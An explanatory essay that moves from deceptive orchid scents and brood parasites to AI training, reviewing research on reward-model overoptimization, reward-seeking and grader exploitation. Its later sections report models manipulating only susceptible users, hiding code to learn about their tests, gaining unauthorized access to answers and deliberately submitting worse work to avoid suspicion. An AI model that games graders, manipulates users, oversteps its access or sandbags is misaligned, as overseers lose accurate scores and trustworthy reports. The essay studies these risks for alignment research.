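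An orchid's scent can match bee chemicals that repel males as well as those that attract them. Science News' *Phew! Orchid perfume turns revolting* reports that a pollinated early spider orchid gives off slightly less scent overall but more farnesyl hexanoate. Female bees secrete the same compound and line their nests with it, and it repels males. A plant benefits if males skip its pollinated flowers and visit its unpollinated ones, so selection may have shaped the orchid's scent to exploit both responses.

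### A scent that outdoes the local females

The solitary bee *Colletes cunicularius* pollinates the orchid *Ophrys exaltata*. The female's scent contains about 60 compounds, and male antennae respond to 22 of those found on her body. The most important are alkanes and 7-alkenes, which are alkenes with the double bond at the seventh carbon atom. *Population differentiation in female sex pheromone and male preferences* (2007) showed that female scent differs between populations of this bee.

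In 2008 Nicolas Vereecken and Schiestl published a comparison of bee and orchid scents. They had expected the orchid to match the scent of local female bees. Softpedia's *Orchids Deceive Bees With Irresistible Lures* reports that they studied 15 populations and found only slight differences between the orchids' scent and the females'. The orchid's scent consistently contained relatively more of the 7-alkenes with 21, 23 and 25 carbon atoms.

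Vereecken and Schiestl also tested how males respond to these scents. Males preferred both the orchid's scent and that of females from other populations to the scent of local females.

In their interpretation, selection favours an imperfect copy. *Colletes* males do not usually travel far to find a mate, so some nearby females may be relatives, and a male that prefers a slightly unfamiliar scent is less likely to inbreed. An orchid that smells like the right species but not like the local females would benefit from this preference. Vereecken also described the orchids as posing as females from elsewhere, and Science News reported the finding in those terms. That is a stronger claim, because a scent can differ from that of local females without matching that of any other population.

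### Why the scent differs

A preference for unfamiliar females is one of several possible reasons for the mismatch, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | How the orchid's scent should differ from local females' | How males should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | In any direction | No more strongly than to local females, except by luck |
| Constraint | In whatever way the plant's chemistry dictates | No more strongly than to local females, except by luck |
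| Exaggeration | Towards more of the compounds that attract males | More strongly, but only in that direction |
| Preference for unfamiliar females | In any direction, within limits | More strongly in any direction |

Chance is the weakest of these explanations. Among related *Ophrys* populations in southern Italy that depend on the same bee, the scent compounds that male antennae detect differ more from place to place than those they do not. Random changes should affect both kinds alike, so selection by pollinators has probably shaped the detectable compounds. This does not show that selection favours a mismatch.

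A constraint on the orchid's chemistry is harder to rule out. Bohman and colleagues describe work linking the 7-alkenes of *Ophrys exaltata* to high activity of a single gene, which codes for an enzyme that adds the double bond. Greater activity of that enzyme may increase several 7-alkenes together. The excess of three such compounds may therefore have a single cause, and the orchid may be unable to adjust each one separately. A constraint would explain why the copy is inexact, but it would be a coincidence if the error made the scent more attractive than the original.

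Exaggeration fits the direction of the difference better than a general taste for novelty does. The orchid has more of the compounds that attract the males, and peak shift could produce a preference for such a blend if males have to tell females from something that smells less strongly of 7-alkenes. *Deception in plants* (Schaefer and Ruxton, 2009) discusses the same distinction for deceptive plants in general, between those that mimic a particular model and those that exploit a bias in an animal's perception. On this reading, the flower is more like an oversized gull's egg than an imitation of a female from another population.

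The males' preference for foreign females is the best evidence for the novelty explanation, because foreign females need not have more 7-alkenes than local ones. Swapping scents between two populations would test this clearly. If males in each population prefer the other's females, a preference for more 7-alkenes cannot explain it, because only one population's females can have more. Researchers could also make a blend that has less of the three alkenes than local females have, but differs from their scent as much as the orchid's does. Males should prefer this blend if they are drawn to unfamiliar scents, but not if they are drawn to a stronger signal.

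Vereecken and Schiestl found that the orchid's scent differs chemically from that of female *Colletes* but attracts males more strongly. This seems to be an example of the perceptual exploitation that Kikuchi and Pfennig expected to be rare, because a model should usually evolve to provide whatever receivers prefer. Female *Colletes*, however, would gain little from a more attractive scent, because males are so numerous that almost every female mates as soon as she emerges. Only about one flower in ten receives a visit, so a scent that raised a flower's chance from 10 to 12 per cent would increase its success by a fifth. And if males prefer unfamiliar scents, local females could never evolve one as attractive as the orchid's, since any scent they all shared would become familiar.

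If deceptive flowers became common, males might get used to their scent, and the advantage of smelling different would shrink. The argument that imperfect mimicry benefits an orchid therefore works best when the orchid is rare.

### Finding a new victim by accident

Selection can improve an exploit only after a flower has attracted its first few males, and hybridization is one way a flower can come to attract them. *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids* describes a place where two *Ophrys* species grow together. *Colletes cunicularius* pollinates *Ophrys arachnitiformis*, and *Andrena nigroaenea* pollinates *Ophrys lupercalis*. The bees do not keep strictly to these orchids. The researchers saw a *Colletes* male with pollen on his head trying to mate with *Ophrys lupercalis*, and such mistakes can produce hybrids.

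The researchers extracted the scents of both species and their hybrids and tested them on patrolling males of three kinds of bee. The hybrids' new scent attracted *Andrena vaga*, a bee that pollinates neither parent. Nothing had selected the hybrids for attracting this bee, so the attraction was initially accidental, like a fritillary's attraction to a car indicator. Unlike an indicator, though, a flower can pass on its scent, so if visits from *Andrena vaga* led to seeds, selection could start to fit later generations to this bee.

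However, both parents already made bee-like blends of alkenes, so the hybrids' mixture was far more likely than a random scent to resemble that of another bee. Attracting a few males is also not enough to establish a new lineage, which would have to set seed and keep its scent through further rounds of crossing. Such crossing tends to break up new combinations.

Even without hybrids, a small change in scent may sometimes be enough to attract a different pollinator. *Floral scent and species divergence in a pair of sexually deceptive orchids* compares the fly orchid, which wasps pollinate, with a close relative, *Ophrys aymoninii*, which depends on a bee. Their scents differ mainly in two alkenes and a wax ester. When the researchers added these three compounds to fly orchids, the flowers attracted the bee that pollinates *O. aymoninii* and prompted one attempt to mate. A single attempt is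 weak evidence, but it suggests that a flower can become attractive to a different insect without much change to its colour or shape.

### Do pollinators evolve in reply?

Orchids clearly evolve to exploit insects. For this to become coevolution, being fooled would also have to reduce the number of offspring the insects have. *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* seems to have this effect on female wasps as well as males. Males quickly learn to avoid places planted with unrewarding flowers, so a wingless female that emerges among the orchids may attract fewer mates. In one field experiment, the females' scent was more effective at attracting males the further it was from an orchid patch. A female could therefore improve her chances of mating by walking away before she releases her scent. But the experiment measured only the males' responses and did not show that females have evolved to walk further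 where orchids grow.

A male that mistakes an orchid for a female usually loses some time and energy, and with *Cryptostylis* he also loses sperm. He loses far more by ignoring a real female. Suppose he loses 100 times as much by missing a female as by visiting a flower. If half of the scents he meets come from orchids, the acceptance-threshold formula for eggs implies that he should ignore a scent only if orchids are at least 100 times as likely as females to produce it. If nine in ten come from orchids, the required ratio is still about 11. Few scents could meet that standard when the flower uses the female's own compounds, so males may do best to keep responding even where orchids are common.

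Wasting sperm on orchids also does limited damage, because the unfertilized eggs of bees and wasps develop into males. A female who fails to mate can still produce sons, which may pollinate orchids.

Male wasps learn to avoid places where they have encountered the orchids. Phillips and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with patches of *Cryptostylis* flowers, in which about three-quarters of the wasps left a patch straight after their first visit to a flower. A third of those that landed tried to mate on that first visit, compared with 22 per cent on a second and 11 per cent on a third. Moving the flowers restores the response, and Phillips's team moved their plastic flowers at least ten metres after each trial. Males can avoid a place without being able to tell an orchid from a female. This works because a flower stays in one place, whereas a real female soon mates or leaves.

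Male *Andrena nigroaenea* also learn scents. *Evolution of reproductive strategies in the sexually deceptive orchid Ophrys sphegodes* (2000) found that after a male tries to mate with a flower, he avoids that flower's particular scent. Visits are rare, so an early spider orchid benefits if the male still visits another flower on the same plant, which is more likely if the plant's flowers smell slightly different from one another. But if their scents differ too much, they no longer resemble a female bee's, which may be why the compounds that bees detect vary less than the compounds they don't detect.

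The lip pattern of *Ophrys heldreichii* may have the opposite effect. The pattern differs between plants but is similar among flowers of the same plant. In a laboratory test, honeybees learned to distinguish flowers from different plants but not flowers from the same plant. The researchers suggest that a male bee that learns the pattern will avoid every flower on that plant, which reduces self-pollination. Both accounts are plausible, but biologists can evidently explain variation as an adaptation whether it brings males back or keeps them away. Comparing the number of seeds produced by plants with more and less varied flowers would give better evidence than the variation itself.

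Learning can reduce an orchid's success without any evolution in the insect. *Floral scent and species divergence in a pair of sexually deceptive orchids* found that individual plants had lower pollination success in dense patches, as expected if males learn to avoid those patches. This could favour orchids that attract a different insect. But males may have learned to avoid unrewarding places long before deceptive orchids existed, since doing so would also keep them from returning to females that will not mate.

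Showing that insects have evolved defences would require comparing populations. If males from places with deceptive orchids distinguished flowers from females better than males from places without these orchids, even when neither group had met a flower before, the orchids would probably be responsible. Comparisons of this kind have provided evidence of defences against brood parasites. For example, village weavers lay less varied eggs where the diederik cuckoo is absent. The experiments with bees and wasps show learned avoidance and a possible escape for females, but no inherited defence against orchids. Selection can still fit the flower closely to the insect, because plants with less attractive scents set fewer seeds whether or not the insects are evolving.

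## Experiments on what AI training learns to exploit

Developers train language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, by keeping whatever scores well. In one common version, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and then replaces the people, because it can score far more answers than they could. The language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is one kind of grader, the term for anything that does the scoring. Developers can also use ratings from users directly, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests.

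A grader, like a host bird, responds to a proxy, so training can end up exploiting the grader. The exploit may be crude, such as giving answers that are far too long, or it may be specific to one grader's weaknesses.

### How far a score can rise before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimization pushes a reward model's score too high. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against one smaller model's score, which was the proxy, and checked the results against the gold model's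 score, which was the goal.

The team optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model as it is, but produces n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the distance between the original and optimized answers, calculated as the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score then closely followed

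best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

where α reflects how much optimization helps and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop. For best-of-n this is at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. With reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Any further optimization makes the answers worse than if nobody had optimized them at all.

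The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the data used to train the proxy, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores without limit, much as oystercatchers preferred the largest egg on offer. In other experiments, Gao's team had seen optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

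Excessive length would be a crude exploit, but the gold score would fall whether the policy exploited length or many small quirks of one reward model, so the curves alone cannot show which was the cause. Scoring the same answers with a second proxy, trained on different comparisons, would help to separate the two. Excessive length should raise the scores from both proxies, whereas an exploit fitted to the quirks of one should raise the other's score much less.

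One result from Gao and colleagues suggests that the exploit was crude. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although a larger model might be expected to find a grader's weaknesses sooner. They tried only these two sizes. They did not expect to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which the model actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that the curves might stop holding once models became capable of it.

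Developers can also replace the grader during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that training a new reward model at each of k equal stages would add β × d × log k to the gold score, if α and β stayed the same at every stage. By their formula, the peak would then be k times as far away and k times as high. They note that this can hold only up to some number of stages, and they did not test it.

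*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) clarifies when too much optimization does harm. Like earlier proofs, it treats the measure as the goal plus an error, but it allows the error to depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as the measure rises, even though the correlation between goal and measure disappears among the top cases. For example, if the goal and the error are independent and the goal has twice the variance, about two-thirds of an extreme score comes from the goal.

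They also construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Optimization then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when huge errors are rarer, the opposite of what the earlier work on independent errors would suggest. So where a grader makes its errors can matter as much as how large they are.

### A shortcut learned from a reliable grader

Training can also leave a model relying on a bad proxy when the grader makes no mistakes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint that someone else had suggested a particular answer. The grader rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint. In different runs, the hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time.

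After 100 rounds of training, the researchers tested each model on the same 512 problems, presenting each problem with two different wrong hints and checking whether the answer changed with the hint. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, or with no hints.

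These results make sense if the model was bad at arithmetic. With four options, a guess is right 25 per cent of the time, so a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as guessing. A model that could do the sums would have gained nothing by relying on the hints. The learned rule was also crude, since a model trained with hints that were wrong half the time still followed nearly all of them. When every hint in the test was wrong, the model was in something like an evolutionary trap, because a cue that had been useful in training now led it to the wrong answer.

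Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track selection. For a trait that can be read from an answer, one round of training changes the average level by the covariance between the trait and ω, the factor by which that round multiplies each answer's probability. For example, if 40 per cent of answers follow the hint and a round of training makes each of them 10 per cent more likely, the covariance is 0.4 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.04, so the share rises to 44 per cent. A trait also spreads if answers with it tend to score higher for some other reason, even when the grader doesn't respond to the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker.

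By this definition, following hints was only partly a hitchhiker, because it helped the model score in the runs with useful hints. The researchers' simulation of 8,192 possible answers provides a purer example, a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. Because they built in that correlation, the simulation illustrates the equation but does not show how often hitchhikers occur in real training.

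They also tracked 15 internal features of a language model with 2 billion parameters while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened within five rounds, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The equation fit the changes closely but cannot predict them, because ω is known only after a round ends.

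### Selection by alignment tests

Developers also select among whole models, since those that do well on tests are more likely to become the basis for later ones. Eicher (2026) simulated this selection in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using populations of models that each hold a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, its effect on the world, and a signal, its effect on the model's score on an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its evaluators want. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive.

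In the simplest version, values and signals follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. Before any selection, the deceptive share is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This share is 25 per cent if the test is unrelated to value, about 10 per cent at a correlation of 0.8 and zero at a correlation of 1. With an uninformative test, selection raised the share from 25 to about 35 per cent. Such an increase follows almost directly from the assumptions, because selection removes beliefs with negative signals, and if signals are unrelated to value, half of the remaining beliefs are harmful.

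Another version draws beliefs from three clusters, which Eicher calls benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs, 31.8 per cent of the final population's beliefs were deceptive. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the 10 per cent covers only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8 per cent includes every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, some of which also occur in the other clusters.

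The real increase could be much smaller. If the benign and neutral clusters are equally large, and values and signals in every cluster vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 24 per cent of beliefs would count as deceptive before any selection. The share would then have grown by only about a third. On the same assumptions, a population that draws half its beliefs from the deceptive cluster would start at 51 per cent, and Eicher's population of this kind ended at 55 per cent.

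The simulation's design also determines which beliefs do worse. Eicher gave the benign and deceptive clusters the same average signal, 0.7, and the neutral cluster only 0.2. The test therefore favours deceptive beliefs over neutral ones and can barely distinguish them from benign ones.

Eicher then tried to improve the tests. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change test scores, and it reduced the models' average true value by 0.06. Steadily raising the correlation between signal and value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both improvements with mutation, which randomly replaces some beliefs between generations, gave the best results. It reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value by 0.12, while test scores stayed about the same.

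Eicher simulated better detection by raising the correlation directly, so it was almost bound to reduce deception. The less predictable results were that targeted questions backfired on their own and that the combination avoided the drop in test scores. But Eicher did not test the improvements in pairs, so better detection and mutation might have done as well without the targeted questions. The simulation also provides little evidence about how precise an exploit could become, because beliefs cannot adjust to a test's weaknesses except through random replacement by other beliefs.

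### Manipulating only the users on whom it works

An exploit that changes with the evaluator would be better evidence of precision. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues reported one in language models trained by reinforcement learning on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

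Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, and that manipulation raises their ratings by one point and lowers everyone else's by one point. Manipulating everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, while manipulating only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.02. That average gain is small, but the gain in each conversation with a susceptible user is a full point. Training that compares different answers to the same user can therefore reinforce selective manipulation, however rare susceptible users are.

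A language model can treat different users differently because it reads their messages before it replies, whereas a cuckoo finch lays its eggs haphazardly among the nests of its host species. Williams and his colleagues decided which simulated users would be susceptible, so their experiment cannot show how many real people are, but the selective targeting came from the training. Further safety training and using another model to filter out harmful answers helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

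### Doing whatever the grader rewards

Since then, researchers have found models whose behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

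To test whether a model follows graders' preferences or users', researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents reported, for example, that graders reward double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model follows the graders' preference over the users'.

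The documents had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because in early trials the models treated one party's preference as a clue to what others wanted. The documents also described only what people and graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no described behaviour to imitate. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model favoured.

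The team then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later snapshots sided more with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

Another test made the model choose between completing a task and keeping a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

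| Snapshot of o3 | After documents saying the grader rewards completing the task | After documents saying the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Compared with documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, documents saying that it rewards task completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and raised them nearly 70-fold in the late one. Without any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as it did with the task-completion documents, so it was the honesty documents that changed its behaviour. It may already have been acting as if completing the task was what counted. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, but all the snapshots come from a single training run.

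A reward-seeking model changes its behaviour to suit whichever grader the documents describe, somewhat as a young bronze-cuckoo changes its call to suit the host that feeds it. Its behaviour is therefore neither an excess of one feature nor a response to one grader's weakness. Training a model to cheat can strengthen this tendency. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, but versions that others had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

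However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result and found no reward-seeking effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. The invented documents may also have had too little influence, since Højmark and colleagues found that their own models often failed to recall the documents' claims in some tasks.

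### Exploits fitted to a particular grader

Some recent models have also exploited the weaknesses of particular graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. They also describe how Anthropic's Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This resembles a parasitic chick begging just below the intensity at which its hosts would reject it, except that the model arrived at its strategy by reasoning.

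These are individual incidents, so they do not show how often training produces such exploits. Internal measurements of other Anthropic models provide broader evidence. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's internal representations distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were not, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to score. Gao and colleagues had not expected this of their much weaker models.

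The same abilities make such exploits harder to measure. According to OpenAI, models' awareness that they are being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Partly to avoid this problem, they taught models about graders through documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

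### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Working out what each task's grader rewards can help a model on every task, whereas exploiting a flaw in one grader helps only on the tasks that grader scores. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and explores this with a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate by the end.

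Suppose, as a simplification, that a model can learn either a trick that works on one kind of task or a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. The trick starts with a weight of 0.01 and the general strategy with 0.0001, and each round in which either one earns reward multiplies its weight by 1.1.

| 100 rounds of training | Weight of each trick | Weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
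| All on one kind of task | 138 | 1.4 |
| Ten rounds on each of ten kinds | 0.026 | 1.4 |

With one kind of task, the trick stays 100 times as strong as the general strategy. With ten kinds, each trick earns reward in only ten of the 100 rounds, while the general strategy earns it in all of them and ends up about 50 times as strong as any trick.

This outcome depends on the example's assumptions that practice on one kind of task strengthens the general strategy on all the others, and that the strategy earns as much reward as a specialized trick. If a model learned to work out what graders want separately for each kind of task, a variety of tasks would give the general strategy no advantage. Working out what graders want may also be less reliable at first than a trick that already works, although it could improve faster with practice.

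The o3 snapshots cannot test this prediction, because they come from one run and the later ones had more training. Researchers could separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of training by training copies of one model for the same number of rounds, some on a few kinds of task and others on many. They could then use Højmark and colleagues' documents to compare how far each copy sides with the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help show whether variety caused any difference between the copies.

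## The argument from these cases to AI training

The algorithms that train AI models have no goals, and developers do not want anything to fool their graders. The evolution of cuckoos suggests that training could still produce an exploit closely fitted to a grader. The argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection has no intentions. It makes some variants more common because they leave more descendants. (Evidence)
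2. It has still produced exploits that fit their victims closely, such as orchid scents that attract one species of bee. (Evidence)
3. Reinforcement learning also makes whatever scores well more common. (Evidence, because this is how the method works)
4. Training may therefore produce exploits fitted to a grader even if there is no adversary at the start. (Inference)

Retaining what works does not guarantee a close fit. Selection has also retained Jacobin cuckoos, whose large white eggs look nothing like those of the bulbuls that accept them. The inference from these cases to AI training therefore depends on what the grader checks and which variants arise during training.

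The argument also leaves open what a model will be like inside. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the third step more generally: we should expect AI models to have patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. According to the post, people use this reasoning to support quite different predictions. A model that wants reward, a model with a collection of useful habits and a model with some arbitrary long-term goal could all score well in training.

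The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues used to track traits during training, seems to make the parallel with evolution exact. Its full form has a second term:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

One term, the covariance of the trait s with ω, the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability, measures selection. The other term, the average of ω × Δs, where Δs is the change in the trait itself, measures transmission, which in biology covers differences between parents and offspring. If a trait is visible in the text of an answer, Δs is zero, because the same text has the same trait before and after the training round. A feature inside the model can change, however, because training may alter how the model represents the same text. Soubki's team prevented this by training only the layers after the one they measured. Their estimates then correlated at 0.98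 with the measured changes.

The equation supports the analogy less than it seems to. It is an identity, so it would hold equally well if an engineer adjusted the probabilities by hand. It shows that the same equation can describe both processes, but not that they produce similar exploits.

### Is training an adversary?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues against the prediction that an AI model's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. He calls evolution a bad analogy for how AI models gain their abilities, because most of what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, and each generation passes on only a slight change in the balance of traits. This difference is not reassuring about exploits, because a language model that learns a trick in one round of training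 can still use it in the next, while a bronze-cuckoo chick that learns to call like a young thornbill cannot pass on the skill.

Pope also objects to treating training as a security problem. A hacker studies a defence and looks for a way around it, but the principles that govern training do not "think back", so he does not consider them adversaries. He accepts that a misaligned AI model would be an adversary if somebody created one. He says the real task is to build a model that does not game its specifications, and he thinks large pretrained models have brought enormous progress on this. Such models already tend to generalize sensibly from limited examples. The language model RoBERTa, for instance, tended to generalize by linguistic rules rather than superficial shortcuts after enough pretraining.

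Neither a cuckoo's egg nor the selection that shaped it thinks, so Pope's description of training is compatible with the whole argument. His point about pretraining is a stronger objection. A cuckoo lineage has to start from the eggs it already lays, but training starts from a model pretrained on a great deal of text about what people want. This may make good answers easier to find than exploits, though that depends on the task. The small model that Soubki and colleagues trained on arithmetic learned to follow hints, apparently because following them was easier than doing the sums.

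Scott Garrabrant, who helped define the four variants of Goodhart's law, thinks the danger lies in optimization itself, whether or not there is an adversary. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), he illustrates this with random numbers. A number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 only about once in 32,000 draws, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds it. Strong optimization can also turn a tiny error in the target into a completely different result. Of a million random numbers between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 will almost certainly be close to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 will almost certainly be close to 0. With only ten numbers, the two targets would give much the same results.

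Garrabrant's argument explains why a small flaw in a grader can matter a great deal. But it applies equally to an oystercatcher that chooses the largest egg available, so we can't use it to predict whether the resulting exploit will be crude or closely fitted.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* gives a biological example of optimization without an opponent. The biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Selection for fewer adults did not distinguish between the many ways of producing them.

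This experiment resembles AI training more closely than the evolution of cuckoos does, because a person chose the measure and decided which populations would continue. It also shows how hard an exploit can be to predict, since populations under the same selection evolved different solutions. But the cannibalistic populations succeeded by Wade's measure, and were failures only for someone who wanted restrained breeding.

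The post then argues that learning creates a conflict even without a hostile learner. Developers rely on assumptions about their training data and their graders. If an assumption is false, a more capable model is more likely to learn behaviour that works only because the assumption is false, so the developers would be better off with a less capable one. For example, a grader might reward a model for writing good programs and penalize any security flaws it finds. A program with a flaw that the grader can't detect gets full marks, and training makes such programs more likely.

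A commenter replied that a nuclear reactor can also fail because of a false assumption, even though it understands nothing. The author answered that the assumptions at issue are about the learning system itself, such as that a model trained to predict human text will learn to think like a human. Both are right, but about different failures. A false assumption can do harm on its own, as when a lamp disrupts a reflex that works only when the brightest light is the sky. But a learner that gets feedback can find the flaw repeatedly and exploit it more each time.

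*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* treats powerful AI models as something developers must secure themselves against. It compares them to prisoners working in a prison's offices. If the guards watch one office block, the prisoners may dig their tunnel from another. A reply below the post objects that models don't have to start out as adversaries. Until a model becomes one, nothing is working against the developers' checks, and the danger is that a random failure will create an adversary. On this view, developers need very low failure rates more than defences against an existing opponent.

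The history of brood parasites is consistent with this reply. Cuckoos descend from birds that raised their own young, so their hosts had no such opponent at first. But hosts could not keep parasites from evolving, whereas developers can examine a model before they train it further.

### What persists and what the grader can tell apart

These posts are mostly about whether training involves an adversary. Lamps and cuckoos also differ in how much the receiver's response determines what persists. The table compares two biological cases with two ways of using a reward model.

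| Feature | Orchid and pollinator | Cuckoo and host | Fixed reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What persists | Genes of flowers that set seed | Genes of cuckoos that hosts raise | Tendencies behind high-scoring answers | Tendencies behind high-scoring answers |
| Feedback | Graded | Graded in most hosts | Graded | Graded |
| Change in the receiver | Males learn, but no known inherited defence | Many hosts evolve defences | None | Changes at each retraining |
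| Variety of receivers | Many males | Many hosts, often with different eggs | One model | One model at a time |
| Who can redesign the proxy | Nobody | Nobody | Developers | Developers |

A reward model scores every answer, so it can guide a search much as a lenient host does. A pass/fail test of a program is more like a host that accepts only a perfect egg. The kind of training Soubki and colleagues used compares several answers to the same question, and the algorithm learns nothing from them if they all get the same score.

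Each arithmetic run produced 12,800 answers. If a model produced a working exploit once in 1,000 answers, a run would contain about 13 examples for training to reinforce. If it produced one only once in a million answers, a run would have about a 1.3 per cent chance of containing any. A strict grader therefore offers some protection against exploits that a model hardly ever produces.

That protection weakens once a model can reason about its grader. Natural selection depends on mutations, and each intermediate form has to survive. A model can work out a complete exploit before it writes anything, as the models that hid code to learn about their tests presumably did. The cuckoo analogy may therefore make training look safer than it is, because it suggests that exploits must develop gradually.

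The supply of new variants also affects how far selection can raise test scores. In Eicher's simulation, models under strong selection reached an average test score of 0.70 when they could only inherit beliefs, and 0.96 when random new beliefs could replace old ones. With replacement, average true value was slightly negative and fell from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection became stronger, so the higher scores did not reflect better models.

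Variety among graders, like variety among egg signatures, can make a closely fitted exploit less rewarding, but it doesn't weaken crude exploits that work on every grader. Suppose an answer that exploits a quirk of one reward model gains 3 points from that model and nothing from any other, while a longer answer gains 1 point from every model. Training against the first model alone favours the quirk. If developers average the scores of ten models with different quirks, exploiting that quirk adds only 0.3 points, but length still adds 1. Reward models that learned from the same people's choices probably share many biases, so one exploit may work on all of them. Similarly, common cuckoo calls increase feeding even by red-winged blackbirds that have never met a cuckoo.

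Averaging graders also differs from giving each task its own grader, because a model that can tell which grader it faces can learn a separate exploit for each. The models that manipulated only the users on whom manipulation worked did something similar.

### Fixed and retrained reward models

A fixed reward model is more like an orchid's pollinator than a cuckoo's host. Orchid scents can keep improving because, as far as anyone has shown, the insects do not evolve in response. A language model can likewise keep improving its exploit because the reward model does not change.

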